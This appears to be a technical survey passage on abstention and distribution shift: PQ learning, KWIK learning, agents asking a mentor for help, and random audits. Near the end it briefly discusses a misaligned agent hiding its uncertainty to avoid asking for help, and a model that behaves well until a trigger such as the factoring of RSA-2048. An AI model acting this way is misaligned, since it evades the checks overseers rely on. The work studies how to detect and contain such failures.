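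The limit on the rejection rate carries over better to deployment when the deployment distribution Q is closer to P. The rejection rate on Q is at most the rate on P plus TV(P, Q), by the same argument that bounded the detector's false-alarm rate. Also, if no input is more than Λ times as common in Q as in P, the rejection rate on Q is at most Λ times the rate on P.

For the wet roads at the crossing, Λ is 8 and the total variation distance is 0.35. If the system rejects 1% of reference images, it rejects at most 36% of winter images under the first bound and at most 8% under the second.

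### How Rejectron works

The algorithm, Rejectron, looks for test inputs whose answers the training data leave open.

1. Fit a classifier h from the family to the labelled training data. Since the true rule is in the family, a perfect fit exists.
2. Among the rules that agree with h on every training example, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test inputs still accepted.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test batch, reject every input on which the two rules differ, including future ones. Then go back to step 2.
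4. Otherwise, stop. The system answers with h wherever it has not rejected.

Step 2 can use an ordinary training procedure on an artificial data set. The engineers include n + 1 copies of each training example with h's label, and one copy of each accepted test input with the opposite label. The rule with the fewest errors on this data set is the one they want, because disagreeing with h on a single training example adds n + 1 errors, more than disagreeing with h on the whole test batch can remove. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

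When the algorithm stops, the accepted inputs that h gets wrong make up at most a share ε of the batch. The true rule f agrees with h on the training data, so it is one of the candidates in step 2. If h were wrong on more accepted inputs than that, f would disagree with h on those inputs and the algorithm would not have stopped.

This argument doesn't depend on where the inputs came from, so it holds for every batch, including one that an adversary built with full knowledge of h. It is the best argument that abstention guarantees can hold without the i.i.d. assumption, at least for errors within the batch.

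The rejection bound does use the assumption. Rejectron never rejects a training example, and new draws from P resemble them. A family with limited VC dimension has too few rejection regions for one to miss all n training examples by chance and still cover much of P. The engineers also need the batch to be a random sample from Q for the error bound to extend to later inputs.

Detectron, the test for harmful shift that trains classifiers to disagree, is a practical method derived from this idea, but it evaluates whole batches and doesn't decide which inputs to reject.

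### Why the learner needs unlabelled test inputs

Suppose the engineers fix the set of accepted images before deployment. Nearly every classifier misclassifies some ordinary-looking images. An adversary who finds one such image can send thousands of near copies, and the system will accept and misclassify them all.

A learner given the whole batch of test inputs can respond to clusters as well as to individual inputs. If some rule fits the training data but relabels a whole cluster, Rejectron finds that rule and rejects the cluster. Natural shifts can also produce such clusters. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a system trained on lung scans from before 2019, which contained no cases of COVID-19. A single new scan might not stand out, but a large group of similar scans would be suspicious.

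PQ learning uses the batch of deployment inputs, so it doesn't contradict the impossibility results for detectors trained on ordinary data alone. Those detectors' criteria for novelty are set before any deployment inputs are available.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters and built two test sets, each half ordinary lower-case letters. The rest of the first set was capitals. For the rest of the second, they took one misread image of each letter and made 3,000 copies, changing a single pixel slightly each time.

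SelectiveNet, a network that uses only training data to learn when to abstain, did well on the capitals, with an error rate of 0.81%, although it rejected about 46% of the test set. It failed on the repeated mistakes, as any method that ignores the test batch can.

Their own method was a simplified version of URejectron, a variant of Rejectron that uses no labels to decide what to reject. They trained a second classifier to distinguish training inputs from test inputs, and rejected the inputs that looked most like test inputs. With a suitable threshold, the method made few errors and rejected few ordinary letters on both test sets. But they used the test labels to plot the results for all thresholds. Engineers without those labels could measure how many ordinary letters each threshold rejects, but not how many errors it lets through.

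The simplified version has no guarantee either, but the full URejectron has one. It works with any classifier from the family that fits the training data, though it may reject inputs that Rejectron would accept.

### An example with intervals and thresholds

Suppose each input is a single number. Training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and test inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2. The correct answer is "yes" from 0.5 to 1.2 and "no" everywhere else.

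In the first case, the engineers know only that the "yes" region is some interval. In the training data, the answer changes from "no" to "yes" at 0.5 and stays "yes" up to 1. This fixes the left end of the interval, but the right end could be anywhere from 1 upwards. The fitted classifier might say "yes" from 0.5 to 1. The interval from 0.5 to 2 fits the training data equally well and disagrees with that classifier on every test input, so Rejectron rejects them all. This avoids mistakes but makes the system useless. If half of the test inputs had been between 0 and 1, Rejectron would have accepted those and rejected the rest.

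A different initial fit leads to the same result. If the classifier outputs "yes" from 0.5 to 1.4, the interval up to 2 disagrees with it on test inputs above 1.4, so Rejectron rejects those in the first round. In the second round, the interval up to 1 disagrees with it on the remaining test inputs, so Rejectron rejects those too.

Now suppose the engineers assume the rule is a one-sided threshold: "no" below some value and "yes" above it. The training data place that value at 0.5. Every threshold that fits the training data gives "yes" for every test input, so the search finds no disagreement and the system accepts everything. Its answers are right between 1 and 1.2 and wrong from 1.2 to 2, which is 80% of the test inputs.

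Rejectron worked as designed in both cases. The theorem doesn't apply in the second case because the true rule is not a threshold, but the engineers couldn't have learned this from their labelled data, since a threshold at 0.5 fits every training example. Instead of assuming that deployment inputs resemble the calibration set, they have to assume something about the labelling rule, and that assumption matters most in the region where they have no labels.

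A larger family is a safer assumption, but it leaves more answers undetermined, so the system rejects more inputs. Choosing the size of the family is like choosing the separation distance in novelty detection.

### Setting a price on abstention

In *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) assign a penalty of 1 to each wrong answer and a smaller penalty c to each abstention. They aim to keep the average penalty low on the test batch.

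Kalai and Kanade point out that abstaining whenever two rules that fit the training data disagree can mean abstaining on every input, even without a shift, because for many inputs some odd rule will disagree. Their method considers the batch as a whole. For each way of abstaining, it finds the highest total loss that could result from any rule that fits the training data, then picks the way of abstaining that makes this worst case smallest. The calculation uses only the labelled training data and the unlabelled batch.

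The expected cost is at most

c × TV(P, Q) + 2d log₂(3n)/n.

The second term is the usual bound for learning without shift. With d = 2 and n = 10,000, it is about 0.6%. If an abstention is penalized a tenth as much as an error and the total variation distance is 0.35, the whole bound is about 4.1%. This is an average penalty, so it isn't directly comparable with the error bounds for PQ learning. But it avoids the slow √(d/n) rate, because it doesn't separately limit rejections of reference inputs. Kalai and Kanade show that guarantees of this kind imply PQ guarantees similar to the earlier ones, but the reverse is false.

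The first term can disappear if the shift only makes familiar inputs more common. When no input is more than k times as common in Q as in P, the expected cost is at most 2dk log₂(3n)/n. For the wet roads, k is 8, so with 100,000 examples and the same d and c, this bound is about 0.6%, compared with 3.6% for the general bound.

These bounds hold on average over samples. A bound that holds with high probability must allow an extra cost on the order of c/√n.

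### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

Rejectron and the classification method of Kalai and Kanade both need a procedure that finds the rule with the fewest errors on any data set, however noisy. For many simple families, no efficient procedure is known, and the problem is NP-hard. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, made the task easier by letting the learner reject the whole test distribution. Otherwise it must accept and return a classifier. It has to meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

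- Soundness: if the learner accepts, its classifier has an error rate of at most ε on the test distribution.
- Completeness: if the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner accepts.

Soundness holds for any test distribution, so acceptance is a certificate of accuracy, which a two-sample test can't provide.

One of their tests checks that each product of up to k features, such as brightness times contrast, has about the same average in the training and test data. If the averages match, it fits a polynomial to the training labels and accepts. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average is about the same in both data sets. A good fit on the training data therefore stays good on the test data.

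Another test applies to linear classifiers, which separate "yes" from "no" with a flat boundary. The learner estimates the boundary so precisely that only a thin region around it remains uncertain. The learner then accepts if few test inputs fall in that region.

These algorithms are efficient for some families of classifiers, but only when the training inputs follow a known, well-behaved distribution such as a Gaussian. For linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, the running time is polynomial in the number of features. For other families, it can be much longer than for ordinary learning. With D features, known methods for ordinary learning can learn convex regions under a Gaussian distribution in roughly 2^√D time, while any learner that meets these two conditions needs at least 2^(cD) time for some constant c > 0.

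Completeness is a weak guarantee because the learner may reject the entire test distribution if it differs even slightly from the training distribution. Researchers therefore also study tolerant learners, which must accept whenever the total variation distance between the two distributions is small.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that an efficient method for rejecting whole batches gives an efficient method for rejecting individual inputs, if both must work for every training distribution. This holds even though rejecting individual inputs looks harder.

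1. Run the batch learner. If it accepts, accept every input and use its classifier.
2. If it rejects, it has distinguished a sample of m test inputs from m training inputs. Replace the training inputs with test inputs one at a time. At some replacement, the probability of rejection must change by at least about 1/m, which gives a weak way of telling a single test input from a training input.
3. Use many weak distinguishers to divide the input space into regions. In some regions the batch learner accepts. Others contain almost only training inputs or almost only test inputs.
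4. Reject inputs in the regions with almost only test inputs. These regions contain little of P, so the rejection rate on P stays low.

The equivalence means that computational hardness results for PQ learning also apply to batch learners. Without an assumption about the training distribution, learning even linear classifiers in either setting is at least as hard as a long-standing open problem that researchers widely believe to be intractable.

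The learner can get round this obstacle by requesting labels for inputs of its own choosing before it sees the test data, rather than asking a person about unfamiliar inputs as they arrive. Klivans and colleagues use such queries to learn linear classifiers efficiently with no assumption about either distribution. In the basic form of their method, the system accepts an input only if its estimated score is at least 2γ/3 away from zero. Let w be the unit vector that defines the true boundary, and suppose the learner's estimate is within γ/3 of it. For any input x of length 1, the true and estimated scores then differ by at most γ/3, so the true score of an accepted input has the same sign as the estimate and the answer is correct. This argument holds for any distribution, but it requires the true boundary to be flat.

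### Efficient rejection of individual inputs

In 2024, Surbhi Goel, Abhishek Shetty and colleagues gave the first efficient PQ algorithms for several families when the training inputs come from a fixed distribution such as a Gaussian. They also covered the tolerant version of batch learning. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to families for which the earlier methods were slow or gave no result.

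Their method chooses a limit η on the share of P that the system may reject.

1. Fit a classifier to the training data.
2. Among inputs to which it answers "yes", look for a polynomial of the features with a much larger average in the test batch than in the training data. Do the same for "no".
3. Find a cut-off for which the inputs above it are at least 1/η times as common in the batch as in the training data. Reject those inputs.
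4. Repeat until no such polynomial remains.

Each rejection removes a fraction of the test batch at least 1/η times as large as the fraction of the training data it removes. The method can't remove more than the whole batch, so it rejects at most about a fraction η of P in total. The accepted test inputs then resemble the training data closely enough, as measured by these polynomials, that low training error implies low test error.

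The table compares running times for D features, with errors and rejections held constant. A DNF formula is an "or" of several "and" conditions, such as "wheels and pedals, or wheels and handlebars".

| Family of rules | Training distribution | Earlier PQ algorithms | Iterative Chow filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of a quadratic polynomial | Uniform on strings of bits | Exponential in D | Polynomial in D |
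| Combinations of a fixed number of linear classifiers | Log-concave (includes Gaussians) | None | Polynomial in D |
| DNF formulas with s conditions | Uniform on strings of bits | About D^√s | About D^(log² s) |

Chandrasekaran and colleagues' bound also applies when no rule in the family fits perfectly. Take the rule with the smallest sum of training and deployment errors, and call its two error rates λ_train and λ_test. The share of Q that is accepted and wrong is at most

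λ_test + (λ_train + lowest training error in the family)/η + ε.

Dividing by η magnifies small imperfections. If λ_train and the lowest training error are both 0.1% and the system may reject 5% of P, the middle term is 4%. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best rule may be wrong on up to 1% of the inputs in each distribution, no learner can guarantee that errors on Q and rejections on P are both below about 3.5%.

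Neural networks are harder to analyse than any family in the table. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, 2025) gives the first provably efficient algorithms for them, in the setting where the learner accepts or rejects the whole test distribution. The algorithms allow any test distribution, but they require a training distribution that rarely produces extreme values. The fastest algorithm runs in fully polynomial time. It covers networks with one hidden layer of smooth S-shaped units and requires stronger conditions on the training inputs.

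These algorithms therefore again require an assumption about how inputs are distributed, but about P rather than Q. This assumption is more acceptable because engineers can collect samples from P and test it. However, camera images would probably fail a test for a Gaussian distribution.

### Agents that stop partway through a task

An agent's early actions affect its later inputs, so a rule for single inputs isn't enough. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to agents that imitate an expert. The agent learns from recordings of the expert's observations and actions in a training environment. It also receives recordings of the expert's observations, but not the actions, in the test environment. For a self-driving car, the test recordings might be dashcam videos from a new city without the steering commands.

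The SeqRejectron algorithm picks one policy that fits the training recordings and a small set of other policies, called validators, that also fit them. The agent follows the first policy and stops as soon as a validator would act differently.

The algorithm needs only a few validators, however long the task is. Suppose it draws K validators at random and an opponent draws one more policy from the same distribution. All K + 1 policies are exchangeable, so the probability that the opponent's policy disagrees with the agent before any validator does is at most 1/(K + 1). The conformal p-value relies on the same rank argument, but here exchangeability holds by construction because the algorithm draws the policies itself. A result from game theory then extends the conclusion to any policy that fits the training recordings, including the expert's.

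For deterministic policies, both the rate of stopping in training and the extra cost in the test environment shrink in proportion to 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors, but the constants are large. With a million candidate policies and δ = 5%, 10,000 recordings from each environment limit the stopping rate to about 18% and the extra cost to about 71% of the highest possible cost of a task. A million recordings lower these limits to about 1.6% and 7%.

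The basic guarantee counts costs only until the agent stops. A self-driving car could steer towards a ditch, hand over to its driver just before the edge, and still have a low cost up to that point. Goel and colleagues therefore also bound the total cost when the expert takes over for the rest of the task. This bound rules out an agent that often hands over in situations where recovery has a high cost.

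One experiment tested a version of the method on a simulated lunar lander. The agent learned from 30 recordings without wind, and the test environment had wind and a stronger initial push. With three validators and a high enough threshold, the agent almost never handed over control in the training environment but still did so in the wind. These results, averaged over 20 trials, support the basic idea, but the heuristic used to choose the validators lacks the theorem's guarantee.

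The theory also requires recordings of a competent expert in the new environment. Such recordings can exist for a city where people already drive, but not for a situation that no expert has handled.

### What the guarantees still assume

A batch represents later inputs only if conditions stay the same after the engineers collect it. Rejectron looks for disagreement where the batch has inputs, so an October batch without snow gives it no basis for rejecting snow. The system may then accept snowy images in January and misclassify them. The engineers could run the algorithm again with January images, but the old rejection rule stays in use until they have collected enough.

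Tasks that can wait avoid this problem because the learner can collect a whole batch before answering. Goldwasser and colleagues mention a filter for explicit images that runs once a day and flags the rejected ones for inspection. A crossing needs an immediate answer, however. Kalai and Kanade show how to decide on a single new input by substituting it for one input in an earlier batch and rerunning the calculation. Their guarantee then requires the new input and the earlier batch to come from the same Q.

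The main guarantee doesn't cover concept shift, although Chandrasekaran and colleagues' bound does include the error it causes. If scooters appear in 3% of images and the city reclassifies them, every rule must be wrong about them either in the training data or in deployment, so λ_train and λ_test add up to at least 3%. But the engineers can't calculate λ_test without new labels, so they can't use the bound to detect the change.

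A system can also satisfy all of these guarantees without answering anything. In the interval example, the system rejected every test input, and in the crossing example, the timer would control the crossing all day. This is less of a problem when only part of a batch is unusual. Even if an adversary replaces some of the inputs, Rejectron answers nearly all of the rest.

Large models make total abstention more likely because they belong to very flexible families. A network that can fit almost any labels can keep its answers on the training data and reverse them on almost any new input. Rejectron would then find disagreement on almost all new inputs, even those from P, and abstain on them. The theorem would not rule this out. For a family with a VC dimension of one million, the formula for ε* gives an error bound of 5% only with about 350 billion labelled examples and as many unlabelled ones.

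Trained networks usually generalise much better than would be expected from such formulas, so engineers might search only among networks that ordinary training could plausibly produce. Detectron does this in effect, and the lunar lander experiment drew its validators from policies that fit the recordings well. But the guarantee then holds only if the search can reach the true rule or something close to it. Nobody has proved that it can for a large image classifier or a language model, and labelled data from P can't show whether it can, for the same reason that they couldn't distinguish the threshold from the interval.

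## Asking a mentor when inputs are unfamiliar

PQ learning needs a batch of deployment inputs before the system answers anything. At the crossing, images arrive one at a time, and a wrong decision can cause an accident that can't be undone. Online learning is the study of systems that learn from inputs one at a time. Many of its guarantees hold for any sequence of inputs, even one that an adversary chooses in response to the system's earlier answers. These guarantees don't require a calibration set or exchangeability, but someone must be able to give the system the right answer when it abstains.

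### Knows what it knows

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) introduced KWIK learning in *Knows What It Knows* as a framework for learners that are not allowed to guess. They designed it for settings such as reinforcement learning, where the learner's choices affect which examples it sees next.

In each round, the learner receives an input and either predicts the answer or outputs "don't know". It sees the correct answer only after a "don't know". Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, gives the definition. For any ε and δ, two conditions must hold together with probability at least 1 − δ over the whole run:

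- Every prediction is within ε of the correct answer. For yes-or-no questions, this means no mistakes at all.
- The number of "don't know" outputs is at most a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the complexity of the family of possible rules.

The simplest KWIK algorithm works for any finite family of rules. It keeps every rule that fits the answers so far and predicts only when all of them agree. Otherwise it outputs "don't know", receives the answer and discards the rules that got it wrong. If the true rule is in the family, the learner never discards it, so every unanimous prediction is correct. Each "don't know" removes at least one rule, so a learner that starts with N rules abstains at most N − 1 times, whatever the inputs.

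For some families of rules, the learner needs far fewer abstentions. If the answer is an exact linear function of n features, the learner abstains at most n times, because it can compute the answer for any linear combination of earlier inputs. But suppose there are 1,024 possible inputs and each rule answers "yes" to exactly one of them. The learner may have to abstain 1,023 times before it knows which one. A learner allowed one mistake could instead answer "no" until it was wrong.

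Balsubramani describes an extension that allows k mistakes and abstains at most (k + 1) × N^(1/(k+1)) times for a family of N rules. For any family of 1,024 rules, allowing one mistake lowers the limit on abstentions from 1,023 to 64. Even a reduction this large would not justify a mistake that caused a collision.

The true rule must also be in the family. *Agnostic KWIK Learning and Efficient Approximate Reinforcement Learning* calls this a major limitation and studies a version that tolerates approximation errors. The simple algorithm gives no sign when the assumption is false. It abstains only when the remaining rules disagree, so at least one of them fits whichever answer it receives. If the true rule is outside the family, the remaining rules may all agree on a wrong answer. The algorithm then predicts that answer without asking, so it never sees the correct one.

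*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK as a special case in which a wrong answer incurs infinite loss and an abstention incurs finite loss. Most real mistakes are less extreme than this but carry some chance of disaster.

### Multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models the chance that an agent avoids catastrophe over T rounds. In each round, the agent observes an input and either takes an action or queries a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μₜ(x, y) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round t if the agent takes action y on input x, given that no catastrophe has happened yet. The chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds is the product of the payoffs.

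Many results in online learning only require the average loss per round to approach zero. This is too weak for catastrophes. An agent with a 0.01% chance of catastrophe in each round has a tiny average loss, but it gets through 10,000 rounds only about 37% of the time. Plaut and colleagues therefore define regret over the whole run:

regret = product of the mentor's payoffs − product of the agent's payoffs.

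The goal is for this total to approach zero as T grows. The share of rounds in which the agent queries the mentor should also approach zero, so that the agent becomes self-sufficient. The agent learns only from the mentor's actions and never observes the payoffs, since a safe round doesn't reveal how close the agent came to disaster.

To carry knowledge from one input to another, the agent relies on an assumption called local generalisation. Write m(x) for the mentor's action on x. Then for some constant L and all inputs x and x′,

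|μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′).

If the mentor has shown what to do in a similar situation, copying that action adds little risk of catastrophe. With L = 1, copying from an input 0.001 away adds at most a 0.1% chance.

### Why rare queries can lead to catastrophe

Plaut and colleagues prove that even with this assumption, an agent that rarely asks can do almost as badly as possible. To illustrate their construction, suppose inputs are random points between 0 and 1, the run has a million rounds, and the agent may ask 100 times.

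1. Divide the range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and a coin toss decides which.
2. The other action carries a risk equal to the distance from the input to the nearest edge of the section. The risk is at most 1 in 20,000 and falls to zero at the edges, so local generalisation holds with L = 1.
3. An answer in one section gives no information about any other. The agent therefore learns the safe action in at most 100 sections and has to guess in the other 9,900. It guesses wrong in about half of them.
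4. That makes about 495,000 wrong actions with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each. The chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about e^(−12.4), or four in a million. The mentor avoids it with certainty.

With only 100 sections, the agent could ask once in each. With a million, each risk would be so small that even an agent that was always wrong would survive about 78% of the time. Plaut and colleagues therefore keep the number of sections between the number of queries and the number of rounds as T grows. The worst-case regret then approaches 1 for any algorithm whose query rate approaches zero.

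The inputs in this construction are i.i.d., and the result holds even if the agent knows L and every input in advance. An agent can therefore know the input distribution perfectly and still fail, because it doesn't know which actions are safe.

### When the mentor's policy is learnable

The mentor in that construction follows a policy that gets more complicated as the run gets longer. The positive theorem rules this out by assuming that the policy belongs to a known family of limited complexity. It has two versions:

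- The family has finite Littlestone dimension. This is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best learner, if the learner sees the right answer after every round. The inputs can then be any sequence at all.
- The family has finite VC dimension, and the inputs are σ-smooth. An adversary can choose a new distribution in every round, but can't make any region more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution.

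The second version covers more families. Consider the rule "brake when the gap is below some value". Its VC dimension is 1, but its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can keep choosing gaps in the middle of the range that is still undecided. (Plaut and colleagues give a separate algorithm that handles such thresholds, with any sequence of inputs, when there is only one feature.)

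The main algorithm combines an ordinary online learner, called Hedge, with a check for unfamiliar inputs.

1. Choose a finite set of policies that approximates the family, and give each one equal weight.
2. In each round, query the mentor with a small fixed probability. After such a query, lower the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. In the other rounds, pick a policy at random according to the weights. Its action is the proposal.
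4. Find the nearest stored input for which the mentor chose the proposed action. If it is further away than a set tolerance, query the mentor and store the answer. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

Step 4 compares the proposed action with the mentor's answers for similar inputs, whereas an ordinary novelty detector checks only whether the input is familiar. At the crossing, for example, an image might closely resemble many images for which the mentor kept the lights red. If the proposal is green and no similar image has a green answer, the agent still asks the mentor.

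Hedge limits how often the agent's action differs from the mentor's, and the check limits how much regret each difference can add. For n features and T rounds, the algorithm sets the tolerance to T^(−2/(2n+1)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of mistakes grows like T^(1/(2n+1)), but the regret from each one shrinks faster, so the total regret falls like T^(−1/(2n+1)). The query rate falls like T^(−1/(4n+2)), because only a limited number of inputs can be further than the tolerance from all earlier inputs with the same action, and longer runs need fewer random queries per round.

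These rates depend heavily on the number of features. The table applies them without constants or logarithms, so it shows only how the rates change.

| Features | Regret, million rounds | Rounds with a query | Regret, trillion rounds | Rounds with a query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 2 | 6% | 25% | 0.4% | 6% |
| 10 | 52% | 72% | 27% | 52% |

The theorem compares runs of different planned lengths, and the agent has to know T at the start. Within one run, the random queries continue at the same rate to the end. The computation is infeasible for most policy families. With one feature, a million rounds and a VC dimension of 10, the upper bound on the number of policies in step 1 is about 10⁵⁶.

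The regret also compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs. If an agent drives onto ice where even the mentor would probably crash, this comparison leaves out the decision to go there. Plaut and other co-authors later extended the approach to environments that the agent's actions can change permanently.

### When similar inputs need opposite actions

Suppose an agent at a crossing decides whether to give cars a green light. It describes each image with two numbers between 0 and 1, one for brightness and one for the amount of traffic.

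| Image | Brightness | Traffic | Mentor's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road at dusk (stored) | 0.30 | 0.20 | Green |
| Same road, child in dark clothes crossing (new) | 0.31 | 0.20 | Red |

The two images are 0.01 apart. If the tolerance is 0.05 and the proposal is green, the agent gives cars a green light without asking. Suppose this has a 50% chance of killing the child. Local generalisation can then hold only if L is at least 0.5/0.01, or 50. The theorem then limits the harm from a single mistake to 50 × 0.05 = 2.5, which is useless as a limit on a probability.

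Limiting the loss from a mistake to 1% would require a tolerance of 0.0002. The agent would then ask about the child, but also about many harmless images. A grid with that spacing has 25 million cells, compared with 400 at a spacing of 0.05. With two features, the algorithm chooses a tolerance of 0.0002 only for runs of about 1.8 billion rounds.

If the child's presence changed neither number, no value of L would be large enough. A longer run wouldn't help, because every policy that uses only these two numbers treats the images alike. A third feature, equal to 1 when someone is on the road and 0 otherwise, would solve the problem. The images would be more than 1 apart, the agent would ask, and L could be as low as 0.5 for this pair.

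Plaut's research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, gives a medical example. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry similar cancer risks. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a distance measure based on size alone would be misleading, and a suitable one would have to place the two spots far apart.

A similarity measure can also be too sensitive and place harmless variations far apart. The agent then asks the mentor too often, much as the monitor that used Mahalanobis distance flagged nearly all harmless Swahili conversations.

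The agent needs only the distance to the nearest stored input, which a novelty detector's score might supply. Plaut and colleagues note that it doesn't need the value of L or an explicit list of features. But without L, the operator can't calculate how much risk remains in a run of a given length. The operator also can't verify the assumption from the agent's records, which contain the mentor's actions but not the chances of catastrophe.

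Some assumption of this kind is necessary. Plaut and colleagues consider a mentor who acts differently in one small hidden interval of inputs, where any departure from the mentor's action is fatal. Even though the inputs are i.i.d. and the policies are simple, any agent whose query rate approaches zero will almost certainly make a fatal mistake if it runs long enough.

### What the mentor has to provide

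The theorem guarantees only that the agent does nearly as well as the mentor. Suppose the mentor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in each round. Over a million rounds, the mentor has about a 0.005% chance of avoiding catastrophe, so an agent certain to cause one would have a regret of only about 0.005%. Plaut and colleagues therefore argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

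The mentor must also follow a fixed policy. When the city reclassified scooters, the correct answers changed while the images stayed the same. If a mentor's instructions changed like this, the agent would still have the old answers stored and could keep acting on them. So the theorem allows almost any change in the inputs, but not this form of concept shift. A mentor whose judgement got worse after hours of answering questions would break the same assumption.

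In the model, the mentor answers at once. Plaut recognises that people may respond too slowly, and suggests that the agent do nothing or follow a safe fallback until help arrives. The crossing can fall back on its timer. A car at speed may have no safe fallback, since stopping suddenly can also be dangerous.

The workload could also be heavy. If a system handles 100,000 images a day and asks a mentor about 10% of them, answering would take about 83 hours a day at 30 seconds per question. Plaut accepts that asking may become impractical when each supervisor has too many agents. He argues that people should not deploy agents in high-stakes settings without at least partial supervision, but expects commercial pressure to do so anyway.

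Finally, the mentor has to recognise the danger. A remote operator watching the same camera feed may not see a child hidden by glare. Regret compares the agent's choices with the mentor's, so if the operator would choose green, an agent that chooses green has no regret, however likely the collision.

### The case for caution and its open problems

Plaut argues for asking for help partly by showing what is wrong with the alternatives. Developers can't train a system on every situation it will meet, because the world keeps changing. They also can't expect it to always generalise correctly, because the training data may not determine the right action. In his example, a robot learns to make coffee on a clear worktop and then finds a vase in the way. Nothing in its training shows whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. Constant human supervision would be too slow and expensive, and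 an AI supervisor might misgeneralise as well. He concludes that agents should detect unfamiliar situations themselves, ask for help, and act cautiously in the meantime.

One objection is that a misaligned agent might hide its uncertainty and avoid asking. Plaut agrees that this is likely, but he proposes his approach as part of training, not as a monitor for catching such agents. The aim is to train an agent that is uncertain about its own objective and therefore has a reason to ask.

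He also reports an experiment on a simpler kind of caution, in which language-model agents could quit a task. It covered 12 models and 144 simulated tasks with tools such as web browsers. When an added instruction told the agents to quit if they couldn't rule out negative consequences, their average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and their helpfulness score fell by 0.03. Another language model assigned the scores. The experiment had no comparison prompt that mentioned safety without quitting, so the option to quit may not have caused the improvement.

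Plaut says his agenda doesn't cover privacy, failures that were already present in training, or harm that arises from interactions between agents that are each safe on their own. He also acknowledges that the theory depends on local generalisation, learnable policies and exact distances between situations, and that "this whole framework falls apart if no mentor is available".

He and Sarah Liaw studied agents without a mentor. Their agent can always abstain for a reward of zero, and it starts with a policy that works well in familiar situations. It tries the policy in gradually less familiar situations and stops where the results are bad. As the run gets longer, its average reward approaches the best possible. But the proof requires rewards to change gradually with unfamiliarity. Unlike the theorem with a mentor, it also assumes that the situations are i.i.d.

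Near misses are another open problem. A car that stops a few centimetres from a pedestrian has done no damage, but its designers should learn from the event. Plaut points out that assumptions of gradual change fit such cases badly, because two almost identical situations can have completely different outcomes.

He says the key question is whether standard novelty detectors measure similarity in a way that suits these theorems. He gives discouraging evidence from later tests on CoinRun, the video game with the moved coin, where several established detectors did no better than asking for help at random.

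## Checks that do not rest on the detector's calibration

An agent with a poor measure of similarity won't reliably ask its mentor for help when it should, and its own records will look normal. To find such failures, engineers need an independent check, one that stays valid when deployment inputs are not exchangeable with the detector's calibration set. Independent checks have assumptions too, but engineers can sometimes run the check in a way that makes them true.

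### Random audits

The simplest independent check is to choose some accepted inputs at random and have a person work out the correct answers. Suppose the system at the crossing accepts 95,000 images on a December day. The engineers draw 300 of them at random, and a reviewer finds no mistakes. If the error rate among the day's accepted images were b, the chance of drawing 300 images without an error would be at most (1 − b)³⁰⁰. That bound is 5% when b is about 0.99%, so the engineers can be 95% confident that the day's error rate was below about 1%.

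The bound holds even if the December images differ from those from June or depend on one another, because the engineers create the randomness it relies on when they draw the sample. An adversary could have chosen all 95,000 images without weakening the bound, as long as the adversary couldn't predict which ones the engineers would draw.

Audits can also detect changes that no unlabelled monitor can. When wet roads raise the selective risk from 0.875% to 3.5%, the expected number of errors in a sample of 300 rises from about 2.6 to 10.5. The city's decision about scooters would raise that number to about 11.6, if the reviewers follow the new rule.

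Rare errors take many audits to rule out. After n audits without an error, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 3/n, so a bound ten times lower takes ten times as many error-free audits.

| Error rate to rule out | Audits needed, all without an error | Reviewing time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 2.5 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 25 hours |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 250 hours |
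| One in a million | 3 million | 25,000 hours |

The work in the last row would take one person more than 12 years full-time. The crossing also takes about a month to accept three million images, and the weather may change in that time. Butler and Finelli similarly argue, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that statistical methods can't feasibly measure the reliability of software on which lives depend.

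Audits give an even weaker bound on the detection rate. Suppose the detector flagged another 5,000 images that day, and reviewers found that 500 of them were novel. If none of the 300 audited images is novel, the accepted images could still include about 940 novel ones. The detection rate could therefore be as low as 500/1,440, or about 35%.

### Verifiability and i.i.d. data

AI alignment researchers have disagreed over whether random checks are an alternative to i.i.d. data or just another way of using it. Those who consider them an alternative point out that deployment always differs from training in some way, if only because it happens later. A model might behave well until someone publishes the factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody has factored it. Tests before deployment would not reveal this problem, even if the data looked i.i.d. in every other respect.

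On this view, the goal is verifiability, meaning that people can check any answer the model gives. If they check randomly chosen answers during deployment, they get a representative sample of the model's behaviour there, whatever data it learned from.

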